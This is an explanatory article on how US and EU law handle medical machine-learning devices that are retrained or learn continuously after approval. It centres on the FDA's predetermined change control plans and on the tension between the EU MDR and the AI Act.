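# Timo Minssen on regulating medical algorithms that learn and change

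## Why changing algorithms do not fit device approval

Regulators in the United States and the European Union control medical devices mainly by checking them before sale. An outside reviewer examines the manufacturer's evidence that a finished product is safe and works, and the permission to sell covers the product that was reviewed. Machine learning strains this arrangement because a program can keep changing after it goes on sale. It gets its behaviour from data, by adjusting itself until its outputs match past cases. The manufacturer can refit it to newer data every month, and some programs could keep refitting themselves in the hospital.

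Timo Minssen, Professor of Law at the University of Copenhagen, is one of the lawyers who took up this mismatch early. He founded the university's Center for Advanced Studies in Bioscience Innovation Law and, according to his university profile page, *Timo Minssen*, works on intellectual property, competition and regulatory law for new health technologies, from genome editing to AI. In *Regulatory Responses to Medical Machine Learning* (2020), Minssen, Gerke and colleagues analysed how US and European regulators approach such medical software. But some of the best-known arguments about change after approval come from papers that two of his co-authors wrote without him.

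### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, gave the example of a program that warns physicians when a hospital patient is about to get worse. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) examines the same example. The program checks the electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood-oxygen signals from the bedside monitor for patterns that appear as a patient becomes unstable.

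If the program is locked, it gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. If it analyzes tonight's recording again in three years, it will raise the same alarm or stay silent, as it did the first time.

Suppose the company then gathers more recordings, retrains the program in its own offices and ships a second version. In the FDA's example, the new version catches the same share of deteriorating patients and raises false alarms at the same rate, but it can also warn 15 minutes before the instability begins, which the old version could not do. A third version may follow. This is an adaptive algorithm that changes in steps. Between updates the hospital runs a fixed program, which the company chose to release and had the chance to test first.

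An adaptive algorithm can also learn continuously. The copy on the ward adjusts itself after each patient, or every night, without anyone releasing a new version. Two hospitals that installed the same program on the same day could be running noticeably different programs a year later, because each copy has learned from its own hospital's patients.

A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same patient signals for as long as it is on sale. Retraining in steps produces a short series of versions, and a tester can run each one on a set of reference patients before release. Continuous learning produces a new version after every batch of data, so by the time a tester has results for one version, the ward is using another. In *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, the German technology association VDE wrote that such systems have no fixed development status, and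 gave this as the reason why they had not been approved as devices for the EU market at that time.

*Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022), a chapter in a book that Minssen co-edited, describes a spectrum from locked algorithms, which people update by hand, to algorithms that learn continuously. A spectrum is probably more accurate than a division into "locked" and "adaptive". The FDA's definition of "locked" fits the middle of the range poorly, since each release of the retrained warning program would count as locked on its own. "Adaptive" covers both continuous learning and retraining in steps, but a decisive objection to the first may have little force against the second.

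In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and makes its own screening decision. Its algorithm was locked. Gerke and colleagues report that every other machine-learning algorithm the FDA had allowed onto the market by April 2020 was locked too. In 2023, Mashar, Chawla and colleagues wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care* that approved algorithms were still locked in practice, and complained that this defeats the point of a technology that can learn from its results.

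### How a device reaches the market

US law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The statute's examples are instruments, machines, implants and the like, all of them physical objects, and the FDA stretched the term to cover software in the late 1980s. Software that is itself a device, without being part of a physical one, goes by the name of software as a medical device. (Some software escapes altogether, including certain programs that only support a clinician's decision.)

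The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with the riskiest in class III, and the class largely settles which route a maker takes:

- A 510(k) submission, named after a section of the statute, argues that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale.
- De Novo classification is for a product of low or moderate risk that has no such predecessor. *Artificial Intelligence in Ocular Oncology* mentions retinopathy screening and the analysis of CT angiograms among the uses for which companies have asked for it. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later products can point to that device as their predecessor.
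- Premarket approval is for class III. The maker has to show safety and effectiveness from its own evidence, usually clinical trials.

On every route, the FDA reviews a particular version of a device. The maker of a device cleared under 510(k) needs a new clearance if a modification could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker judges this first, using FDA guidance. Correcting a typo on a screen does not require a new clearance, but retraining is much harder to exempt because it can change the output for any patient, including patients the company was not trying to help. Gerke and colleagues wrote in 2020 that software whose algorithm changes through use would likely need another round of review. The FDA has since begun to authorise predetermined change control plans, which list future changes.

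Europe has no single agency that approves devices. Under the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a device meets the legal requirements. It can usually do this itself for the lowest-risk devices. For the rest, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have designated to check devices. A device that passes can carry the CE mark and be sold in every member state.

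Diagnostic software can seldom avoid review by a notified body. Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above, as *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* notes, and manufacturers cannot self-certify devices in those classes. Notified bodies are also scarce. Aboy, Minssen and Vayena (2024) report in *Navigating the EU AI Act* that the shortage has delayed the MDR for years and led to extended deadlines. A software update that needs review therefore has to wait for a notified body to become available.

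### The 2020 comparison

In April 2020, Minssen published an article in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* with Sara Gerke, Mateo Aboy, Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen. They define medical machine learning as algorithms that automatically find patterns in medical data and act on the data to guide clinical decisions. They ask how regulators will evaluate these devices to ensure safety and effectiveness, and what other issues need thought when the devices are considered internationally. They examine current US and European regulatory approaches, then discuss data privacy, export, explanation, bias from the training set, bias from context, and trade secrecy.

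Comparing the two legal systems is useful in practice because many of the same products are sold in both the US and the EU. By 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 690 devices that use AI, and Aboy and colleagues expected most of the international manufacturers behind them to come under the EU's new AI Act as well. A company that sells the same algorithm in both markets has to work out how each system treats a change to it. If an update is released in the US while a notified body in the EU is still assessing it, the company has to maintain two versions.

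Some of the wider concerns are separate from the question of whether software should change. Several do bear on it, and they include reasons both for and against change.

Bias most clearly shows why an algorithm may need to change after approval. Training-set bias arises when the patients in the training data do not resemble the patients who later depend on the program, so that it works worse for those who were missing. Contextual bias arises when a program is used in a different setting from the one it was trained in. Price's *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* describes how developers train medical AI in leading hospitals, with experienced practitioners and good data systems, although much of the hoped-for benefit lies in community hospitals and rural clinics, which have different patients and resources. A recommendation that suits a large teaching hospital may be poor advice in a clinic that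 cannot carry it out. An obvious remedy for both kinds of bias is to retrain the program on data from the people and places that the first version served badly, but a rule that freezes the first version prevents this.

Continued learning has a privacy drawback, because a program that keeps learning needs a continuing supply of patient data, whereas a locked one could in principle rely on the data it already had. Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen (2018), in *Machine learning in medicine*, cite a UK survey in which 63% of adults were uncomfortable with the use of personal data to improve healthcare and did not want AI to replace doctors and nurses in their usual tasks. They argue that patients and clinicians will trust machine learning only if it offers data protection, transparency and accountability.

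Opacity and trade secrecy make each update harder to check. PHG Foundation's *Algorithms as medical devices* (2023) treats "black boxes", programs whose reasoning people cannot follow, and "dynamic" devices as the two challenges that machine learning poses for healthcare. Each problem makes the other worse. An engineer who changes one rule in an ordinary program can identify the line and explain what it affects. Retraining can alter thousands or millions of numbers at once, and people can learn the effect only by testing the result. If the company also keeps its data and methods secret, outsiders cannot test the result properly.

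Devices exported to poorer countries have often been tested and approved in richer ones, where reviewers may have had different patients in mind. In its summary of the article, LML, the Cambridge research centre where Aboy is a senior research scholar, mentions the need for tailored policies for low- and middle-income countries.

Minssen worked on the subject both before and after the article. Slides by Minssen (2019) quote Bakul Patel, then in charge of digital health at the FDA's device centre, on wanting staff with hands-on experience of a product's full life cycle. Minssen and Druedahl (2022) presented *Regulatory responses to medical machine learning*, under the same title as the article, at a workshop of the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union in Helsinki. Aboy and colleagues (2024), including Minssen, warn more broadly that a static regulatory approach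 may hold back a fast-moving technology. Their example is the AI Act, whose first draft did not address generative AI at all. Legislators could add it only because the negotiations took so long. Their warning is about statutes going out of date, but a device can also go out of date under a modern statute if the permission to sell it covers only one version.

### The update problem

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen, is the standard statement of that narrower difficulty. The same four, with Gerke as first author, wrote the 2020 "system view" article that discusses the warning program. Gerke and Cohen have also written with Minssen, but he did not co-write either of these articles, and their arguments should not be attributed to him.

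Once a regulator has evaluated a medical algorithm and found it safe and effective, it must decide whether to authorise only the version it reviewed or let the algorithm keep changing. Babic and colleagues call this the update problem. Drugs and ordinary devices do not typically raise it; a tablet, for example, does not change as more people take it. Forbidding changes to a machine-learning algorithm is not a simple solution, because much of the benefit people hope for depends on its ability to change.

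Gerke and colleagues also argue that companies have an incentive to leave their software as it is. When they wrote, a changed algorithm would probably have to go back to the FDA, which takes money and effort. A company that proposes an improvement also signals that the version now on sale is deficient. If the FDA then rejects the update or takes a long time to review it, the company is left selling a product whose faults it has just acknowledged. In the case of the warning program, patients might not get the version that gives 15 extra minutes, even though the company has it.

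This argument is a prediction about what companies will "probably" do, and Gerke and colleagues offer no count of the updates that makers have held back. Some related evidence supports the part about cost. Aboy and colleagues cite a study of how manufacturers coped with the MDR, in which smaller firms described the extra requirements as a threat to their existence and some companies cut their product ranges or withdrew devices from the EU market. If firms drop whole products because of these requirements, they will presumably drop updates for the same reason.

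Still, a cost per review implies that companies will save up their changes and file one large update instead of ten small ones, not that they will stop updating. That is bad for patients, who wait longer for each improvement, and arguably bad for the reviewer, who has more to disentangle at once.

The signalling part looks weaker, because companies announce better versions of their products all the time without much embarrassment about the old ones. Gerke and colleagues say the danger comes when the update is refused or badly delayed, so a quick and predictable review would remove most of it. Makers also have reasons to update, since a competitor with an earlier alarm will win customers, and a maker that learns of a dangerous fault cannot lawfully ignore it. The incentive to do nothing is probably strongest when an improvement would help some patients a little and no customer has asked for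 it.

### The case for locking

There is a serious argument for locking an algorithm. A clinical study shows the reviewer how one version performed on one group of patients, and once the program changes, hospitals are running a version that the study did not test. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* makes this point when it advises developers of models that keep learning to document, validate and monitor changes so that an update does not "silently invalidate" the evidence behind the product.

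Learning does not guarantee improvement. New data can contain mistakes, and a program that trains on them will learn those mistakes. A model can also lose what it learned from old cases as it adjusts to new ones, a failure engineers call catastrophic forgetting. After a winter with many pneumonia patients, for example, the warning program could become worse at detecting internal bleeding without anyone noticing until a patient bled.

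Learning can also make a program unfair. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* gives the example of an algorithm that predicts how patients will respond to a treatment. If older patients have been getting worse care, the algorithm can learn from that record and predict worse outcomes for them. Because this bias appears after the device has received its CE mark, the assessment could not have caught it. More data from real use, the remedy for training-set bias, can therefore also introduce bias. But the article also notes that correcting a known bias can take a long time when a notified body has to review the change.

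Algorithms that change also raise a problem of equal treatment, which Babic and colleagues consider central even though they oppose locking algorithms. They want regulators to check whether an algorithm is reliable on new data and whether it treats similar patients similarly. A continuously learning program can fail the second test just by working as designed, because two patients with identical readings, one admitted in March and one in June, may get different answers. If the June patient comes to harm, investigators will need to reconstruct a version of the program that may have existed for only one night.

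These objections are strongest against continuous learning, where no one reviews what the algorithm learns from new data before it affects patients. They are much weaker against retraining in steps. The company can test the second version on the patients it used for the first, check how older patients fare, keep a copy, and return to the earlier version if something goes wrong. Evidence for the first version does not automatically apply to the second, but the company can obtain new evidence at a cost. Locking an algorithm is also less protective than it seems, because an unchanged program can still perform worse as the patients and the hospital around it change. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to prioritize continuous monitoring over advance plans for changes to the algorithm.

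## How the United States approves changes in advance

The FDA's main answer to the update problem is the advance plan, which Babic and colleagues would rank below monitoring. A company that expects to change its algorithm writes down the changes, says how it will make and test each one, and submits this predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make those changes without applying again. The FDA still reviews updates before they reach patients, but the updates do not exist yet, so the reviewer has to judge a description of each one and a method for testing it.

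### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed the idea in April 2019, in the discussion paper that also described the bedside warning program. The paper made it part of total product lifecycle oversight, which covers a product from development through its use on patients after approval. The FDA asked the public 18 questions and received many comments. Its later guidance cites the "system view" article by Gerke and colleagues among the publications that discussed the proposal.

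A discussion paper has no legal force, but Congress gave advance approval of changes a basis in law in December 2022, when the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act added section 515C to the device statute. Under that section, a change that would ordinarily need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval needs neither if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA can attach conditions, such as labelling that keeps up with the changes, performance requirements, and notice when the device does not work as intended. The section covers all devices, with or without AI.

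A company seeking 510(k) clearance compares its new product with an older device, which may have changed several times under its own plan. Section 515C also requires the company to use the version the FDA reviewed, from before those changes. Otherwise, the company could compare its product with a version that no reviewer had seen.

The FDA then issued guidance for AI devices, first as a draft in April 2023 and then in final form as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version is the FDA's 2025 reissue, which has the same title. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe it as covering the contents of a plan, its review on all three routes to market, and the changes that still need a new submission. The details below come from the December 2024 text, and the reissue keeps its three-part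 structure.

The FDA had not replaced the reissue by October 2026. In June, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) treated it as the agency's definitive position, as did Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) in *AEGIS* in October. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, but only to request comments.

The FDA has settled how a company gets permission for future changes to an AI device, but its guidance on managing these devices over their whole life has moved more slowly. The agency published a draft in January 2025 and still had not finalized it in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the coming fiscal year. An earlier FDA list had placed it among the second-tier documents.

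### What a plan contains

The *description of modifications* lists what the company intends to change. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the company can test, so a promise to "keep improving accuracy" would not do. Three kinds of change generally qualify:

- better performance from retraining on new data of the same type;
- new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner or, within limits, an extra variable like the patient's age;
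- some changes in use, such as adapting the device to a subgroup of its existing patients once the company has enough data on them.

Adapting a device to a subgroup is more or less the remedy for training-set bias, and a ban on all changes would prevent it. A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals if it specifies the local conditions that justify them. However, the statute requires every change to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also generally expects the device to keep the same indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, because it finds most changes to those too hard to judge in advance.

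The *modification protocol* describes how, for each change, the company will handle data, retrain the algorithm, test its performance and release the update, including what it will tell users. The company must set the pass mark for the tests beforehand. Test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from other sites.

One stated goal of the protocol is that the company still produces the same information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA and keeps it on file, so the amount of testing should not fall. The company saves time because it doesn't have to wait for a reviewer to read that information. But a reviewer sometimes catches what a company has missed or preferred not to notice, so the plan has to make up for the lost scrutiny by leaving little to the company's discretion once the results are in.

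The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and how the tests address the risks. In a webinar on the guidance, an official explained that the company should compare each modified version with the unmodified version (transcript in FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025). If a company instead compared each update only with the one before and tolerated a loss of one percentage point each time, five updates could lower performance by five points without any single update failing.

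Plans from the early years can look a little different from later ones, though the substance is much the same. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program for diagnosing the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The update was made under a plan with "pre-specifications" for what may change and an "algorithm change protocol" for how it may change. The updated program had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets, and the company had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

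### Testing an update against the plan

Before releasing an update, the company checks that the plan lists the change, that it made the change by the plan's methods, and that the update reaches the plan's performance level. If so, the company can release the update without a new submission. It records the change and its analysis in its quality system, the internal procedures and files that every device maker must keep.

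If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rules for modifications apply, as though there were no plan.

If the plan lists the change but the company used other methods or missed the performance level, it will likely need a new submission. The FDA reasons that a plan should contain only changes significant enough to require a new submission. A company that releases the update without one has departed from its plan, which would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute. The FDA can then seize the device or seek an injunction. A company is free not to make a change it planned.

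The FDA webinar uses the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The company's plan allows it to retrain the system for speed as long as sensitivity and specificity do not fall below a set level. A retrained version processes images 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the company can release it. The company then wants a version for a different dose of the drug. It must submit that version to the FDA because the plan does not mention doses and the change could significantly affect safety.

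### An illustration: a chest X-ray tool and a new scanner

This example and its numbers are invented. A program flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and hospitals are starting to buy a new scanner model whose images look slightly different. The program's plan lists one kind of change, retraining on images from the new scanner. Under the protocol, the company must test each retrained version on 1,000 patients from hospitals that supplied no training images, 400 with a collapsed lung and 600 without. The program must find at least 90% of the collapsed lungs (its sensitivity), or 360 of the 400, and correctly clear at least 85% of the other patients (its specificity), or 510 of the 600. It must also reach both levels on images from the old scanners.

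The spring update finds 372 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 93%, and clears 534 of the 600 other patients, or 89%. It also reaches both levels on the old scanners. The plan lists the change, the company followed the protocol, and the results are good enough. The company releases the update, files the evidence and revises the label.

In the autumn the company retrains again on a larger batch of images. This version clears 570 of the 600 patients without a collapsed lung, or 95%, so it raises far fewer false alarms. But it fails because it finds only 352 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 88%. Radiologists might welcome that trade-off, but under the plan the company cannot make it alone. It can keep selling the spring version, try again if the protocol allows, or ask the FDA to authorise the autumn version.

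A program that falls short of a 90% pass mark can still pass by chance, though. One that would find only 88% of collapsed lungs in the long run has about a one in eight chance of finding 360 or more in a sample of 400. If the company could retrain and retest on new patients as often as it liked, the chance that at least one of five such programs passed would be nearly even. A careful protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts, and might require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 90%. The spring update would narrowly meet that stricter rule.

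The company proposes a threshold, and the FDA reviewer accepts it or asks for another. The agency's guidance doesn't prescribe the 90% figure, so two competing X-ray tools could have different ones. Afdideh and colleagues complain that neither US nor EU rules specify which metrics should trigger an update or a rollback, or what level of performance is acceptable. Their software, AEGIS, uses both a fixed minimum and a comparison with the original model. In one scenario they constructed for a program that predicts sepsis, a retrained version had a sensitivity of 70.2%. It would have passed if the 66% minimum were the only test, but it was 2.1 points below the original, more than the 1.5 points they tolerated, so AEGIS sent it for clinical review.

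The FDA would find it hard to set one number for everything, because missing a collapsed lung is more serious than missing a benign cyst. But when the number is set separately for each application, much of the protection depends on a negotiation between one company and one review team.

### Automatic and continuous updates

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, so it does not exclude algorithms that learn continuously. The FDA says it "will consider" plans for such changes. Companies must state in the plan whether people or software will make each change and how often to expect one, and the FDA suggests limits on how far automatic updates can go. The agency also urges companies to discuss these plans with it before applying.

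This is an invitation to ask, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* rightly warns that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. The requirements suit retraining in steps much better. A company can run the 1,000-patient X-ray test twice a year, but a program that changes every night would need software to run an equivalent test each night and hold back any version that failed. It would also need a steady supply of new cases with confirmed diagnoses.

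There is little evidence yet of how the policy works in practice. Afdideh and colleagues report that AI devices on the market are generally still locked after authorisation. The FDA said in its webinar that the guidance applies to generative AI devices but makes no specific recommendations for them, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign by June 2026 that the agency had authorised one.

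### How many companies use plans

Plans are optional, and most companies leave them out and file a new submission for each significant change, as before. Three studies provide useful counts of the plans. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined all AI devices the FDA had authorised up to the end of 2024. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Their figures here come from Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, which reports on the letter. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers only radiology, up to April 2026.

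| Count | AI devices | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho, all fields, to end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Dabek and colleagues, all fields, 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| *Evaluating Transparency*, radiology, to April 2026 | 870 | 34 | 3.9% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Carvalho's total and the radiology total include many devices from before section 515C existed, which lowers their percentages. Dabek and colleagues mostly avoid this by starting in 2023, although their sample contains no plan until the third quarter of that year.

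Use of these plans is also growing. In radiology, 22 of the 34 devices with plans were cleared in 2025, after the final guidance came out. Across all fields, the count rose from 15 plans at the end of 2024 to 43 a year later, which suggests about 28 new ones in 2025. If the 794 devices were spread evenly over the three years, that would be roughly a tenth of the year's AI devices. The estimate is rough because it combines two counts made with different methods. Still, 5.4% probably understates how often companies now include a plan, though plans cover only a small minority of devices.

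Most of the early plans had nothing to do with AI. Carvalho counts 53 devices with plans by the end of 2024, of which only 15 were AI devices.

Outsiders cannot always see what a plan permits. According to Eglovitch, 72% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined reported all four elements they looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. *Evaluating Transparency* scored the public documents of the 34 radiology devices out of eight and found an average of five, with some at zero. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or gave a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The FDA lets companies withhold trade secrets from these summaries, so the confidential file may contain details that the summary omits. But the FDA does not review each update made under a plan, and hospitals that want to check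 an update themselves have little information to use.

### Does low uptake support the incentive argument?

Low uptake is consistent with the argument that companies leave their software alone because changing it is costly and risky, but does not prove it. In one respect, low uptake counts against the argument. If repeated reviews were the main obstacle, a scheme that replaces several of them with one should have been popular. A plan also removes much of the danger that Gerke and colleagues saw in proposing an improvement, because the company learns the regulator's decision before it has a better version waiting and an inferior one on sale.

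Another explanation is that a plan takes work, because the company has to know what it will want to change and design tests for software it has not built. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that plans cover only changes the maker can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot do this. The final guidance was also barely a year old when Dabek and colleagues' study period ended. A company whose device is already on sale needs a new submission just to add a plan, so many may be waiting until they have another reason to file. Fear of losing the whole application is a less convincing explanation, because the FDA can authorise the device alone if the company withdraws a deficient plan.

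Dabek and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. According to Eglovitch, they found the process generally accessible to companies with different levels of experience and concluded that "unidentified barriers" remained.

*Regulating AI Adaptation*, an older study by Kevin Wu and colleagues (2024), examined reported updates to FDA-authorised AI devices from a time when plans were rare. Companies reported retraining fewer than 2% of the devices on new data, but reported new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. This suggests that companies were willing to update their products when they had something new to sell. It fits the narrower version of the incentive argument, in which companies mainly neglect small improvements that no customer has asked for.

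A better test would compare how often companies retrain similar devices with and without plans. Nobody has published such a comparison, and it would be difficult to make because companies record updates made under a plan in their own files instead of sending the FDA a new submission.

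## How the European Union treats changes after approval

Congress put the American exemption for planned changes in the device statute. The EU put a similar exemption in the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, but the MDR has none. Most medical algorithms will have to satisfy both laws. Lawyers used to say that Europe had no equivalent of the PCCP, and this is still mostly true for a company that wants to retrain a device in December 2026.

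### Changes under the MDR

Section 4.10 of Annex IX of the MDR requires a manufacturer to tell its notified body about any change to an approved device that may affect safety or performance. According to *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the notified body may then review only the change and add a supplement to the existing certificate, or it may require a new conformity assessment. The manufacturer has to wait for the decision in both cases.

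Retraining almost always meets this test because its purpose is to alter performance, and an improvement counts as much as a deterioration. As written, the threshold is also lower than the American one, which covers only changes that could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness. The MDR has no procedure by which a notified body could approve a planned retraining together with the device. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a comment that Oscar Freyer and four colleagues published in November 2026, argues that manufacturers often choose to sell a static model because of the cost and paperwork of reassessment.

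Another obstacle is Section 17.1 of Annex I, which requires software to ensure "repeatability, reliability, and performance". Hogan Lovells point out that a learning system cannot comply if repeatability means the same output from the same input. This is true of a program that learns continuously, but it is less of a problem for one retrained in steps, because each release is locked. A notified body could perhaps accept a continuously learning program by reading "repeatability" as results that stay within set limits, though the MDR doesn't define the word that way.

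### The exemption in the AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance, described it in the technical documentation and had it checked at the first conformity assessment.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification to include only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. Planned retraining therefore falls outside the definition, whether the software retrains itself or engineers retrain a program that otherwise stays locked. This is true even though the exception is worded for systems that "continue to learn" after sale.

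The Act has no counterpart to the FDA's detailed guidance on test data, pass marks and the number of changes a plan may contain. Hogan Lovells expect the exemption to cover only gradual changes that leave the device's functions and intended use largely unchanged. That limit would be roughly the same as the FDA's.

### The joint guidance of 2025

The two laws therefore treat the same update differently. In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and its Artificial Intelligence Board, both made up of member-state representatives, tried to reconcile them in joint guidance numbered MDCG 2025-6 and AIB 2025-1 (MDCG 2025). In their view, a change exempt under Article 43(4) should not count as a change to the certified device under Section 4.10 of the MDR either. If notified bodies accept this reading, the EU has a working equivalent of the PCCP.

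Notified bodies do not have to accept the guidance. It carries a notice that its views are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law. Hogan Lovells doubts that every notified body will follow it. A body that lets an update through could later be accused of skipping a check the MDR required, and the firm notes that the Court's case law has increased the liability risk. The firm offers no survey of what notified bodies do, but the incentive it describes is plausible. A notified body gains little by choosing the more lenient reading and may share the blame if the update harms someone. However, it will at least have examined the plan before certifying the device.

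In the United States, the agency that authorises a plan also enforces the rules on changes. Europe had 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), so two of them could treat identical plans differently.

Companies also have little guidance on how to write a plan. MDCG and the Board want the changes to be "clearly specified" but also adaptable to the device's "evolving nature", two demands that are in tension. They want the plan to describe the device's initial performance and how the company will validate and manage later changes. They pointed to work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, as the likely basis for more detailed EU guidance. In *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices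 in the European Union*, Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) found in the literature they reviewed that some companies already use the FDA's guidance to navigate EU procedures.

### One retraining under both laws

The invented chest X-ray program can show where the laws differ. Suppose its maker first sells it in Europe in late 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to medical devices. Because the program informs a diagnosis, the MDR requires a notified body to assess it, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The company goes through one conformity assessment, because Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds that Act's requirements to the MDR procedure. The technical file contains the same plan as in the American example, and the notified body examines the plan and certifies the device.

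The spring update passes the plan's tests. Under the AI Act the company needs no new assessment, because it planned the change and stayed within the plan. But under the text of the MDR, the retraining has affected performance, so the company must go back to its notified body. If that body follows the joint guidance, the company can release the update and record it in its own files. If it doesn't, the company cannot release the update until the MDR review is over, so the AI Act's exemption saves no time.

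The autumn version is below the minimum sensitivity, so neither exemption covers it. The notified body has to review the change under the MDR. The company probably also needs a new assessment under the AI Act, because an unplanned fall below the approved sensitivity would affect compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement.

### The law in December 2026

If the company sells the same program in December 2026, the answer is simpler but worse for the company, because the high-risk rules for medical devices will not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

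The delay complicates planned changes. MDCG and the Board reasoned in 2025 that an AI medical device does not count as high-risk until the article that classifies it applies, which will now be in August 2028. Until then, there are no high-risk medical devices for Article 43(4) to exempt, and the joint guidance interprets the MDR in line with a rule that does not yet apply to these products. A notified body could still accept an advance plan, but it would be applying Article 43(4) by analogy.

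The transitional rule may also discourage updates. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can go on selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The 2025 guidance had treated each unit separately, so the new rule is more lenient toward old products. After a significant design change, however, the model must meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment. A company that launches the X-ray program in 2027 and retrains it in 2029 might therefore lose its exemption.

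It is unclear whether a planned retraining would count as a significant design change. Article 43(4) uses a different term, "substantial modification", and presupposes an AI Act assessment that the older device never had. Gerke and colleagues argued that the cost of review gives companies a reason not to update their software. For an older device, that reason could be much stronger, because one update might end an exemption covering the whole product.

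The 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit duties under the AI Act where device law already gives equal or better corresponding protection, and the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The power to limit duties covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which deal with matters such as risk management, data, documentation and quality systems. It does not cover Article 43, so the Commission can cut duplicate paperwork but cannot use this power to settle how the two laws treat a planned change.

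Parliament had wanted to go further, and on 26 March 2026 it voted by a large majority to move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, Medical Device Network reports. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Lawmakers instead put AI requirements into the legislation for those products. The Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of rules, and its position prevailed in the deal of 7 May. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the trade association that had lobbied for the single route, complains that industrial AI was exempted after pressure from Germany while medical devices were not. The association named the revision of the MDR as its next target.

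### The proposal to put plans into the MDR

That revision is the Commission's proposal COM(2025) 1023 of December 2025. Under the proposal, notified bodies would sort changes into three groups: those a manufacturer can make without telling anyone, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. "Where appropriate", the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a predetermined change control plan. A company could then rely on the MDR itself, and a notified body would no longer have to take the legal risk of relying on non-binding guidance.

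The proposal would also move the MDR to Section B of the AI Act's annex, which legislators have since declined to do in the Omnibus. If they did, Article 43(4) would stop applying directly to medical devices, and planned changes would depend entirely on the MDR's own provision on plans. If legislators made the move but dropped that provision, planned changes would be treated less favourably than before.

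None of this is law yet. In late August 2026 Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal, and Parliament's public health committee had a draft report with amendments. Freyer and colleagues expected adoption in 2027 or 2028, probably with further changes, and did not rule out that the reform would fail.

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but object that they cover only foreseeable changes. They give the example of a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new data and may develop in ways its maker cannot list beforehand. Another example is an AI agent that consults a database such as PubMed, the index of medical research. Its answers may change as the database grows, even if nobody modifies the agent. The researchers also observe that under American law a plan gives a company only as much freedom as the regulator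 will accept.

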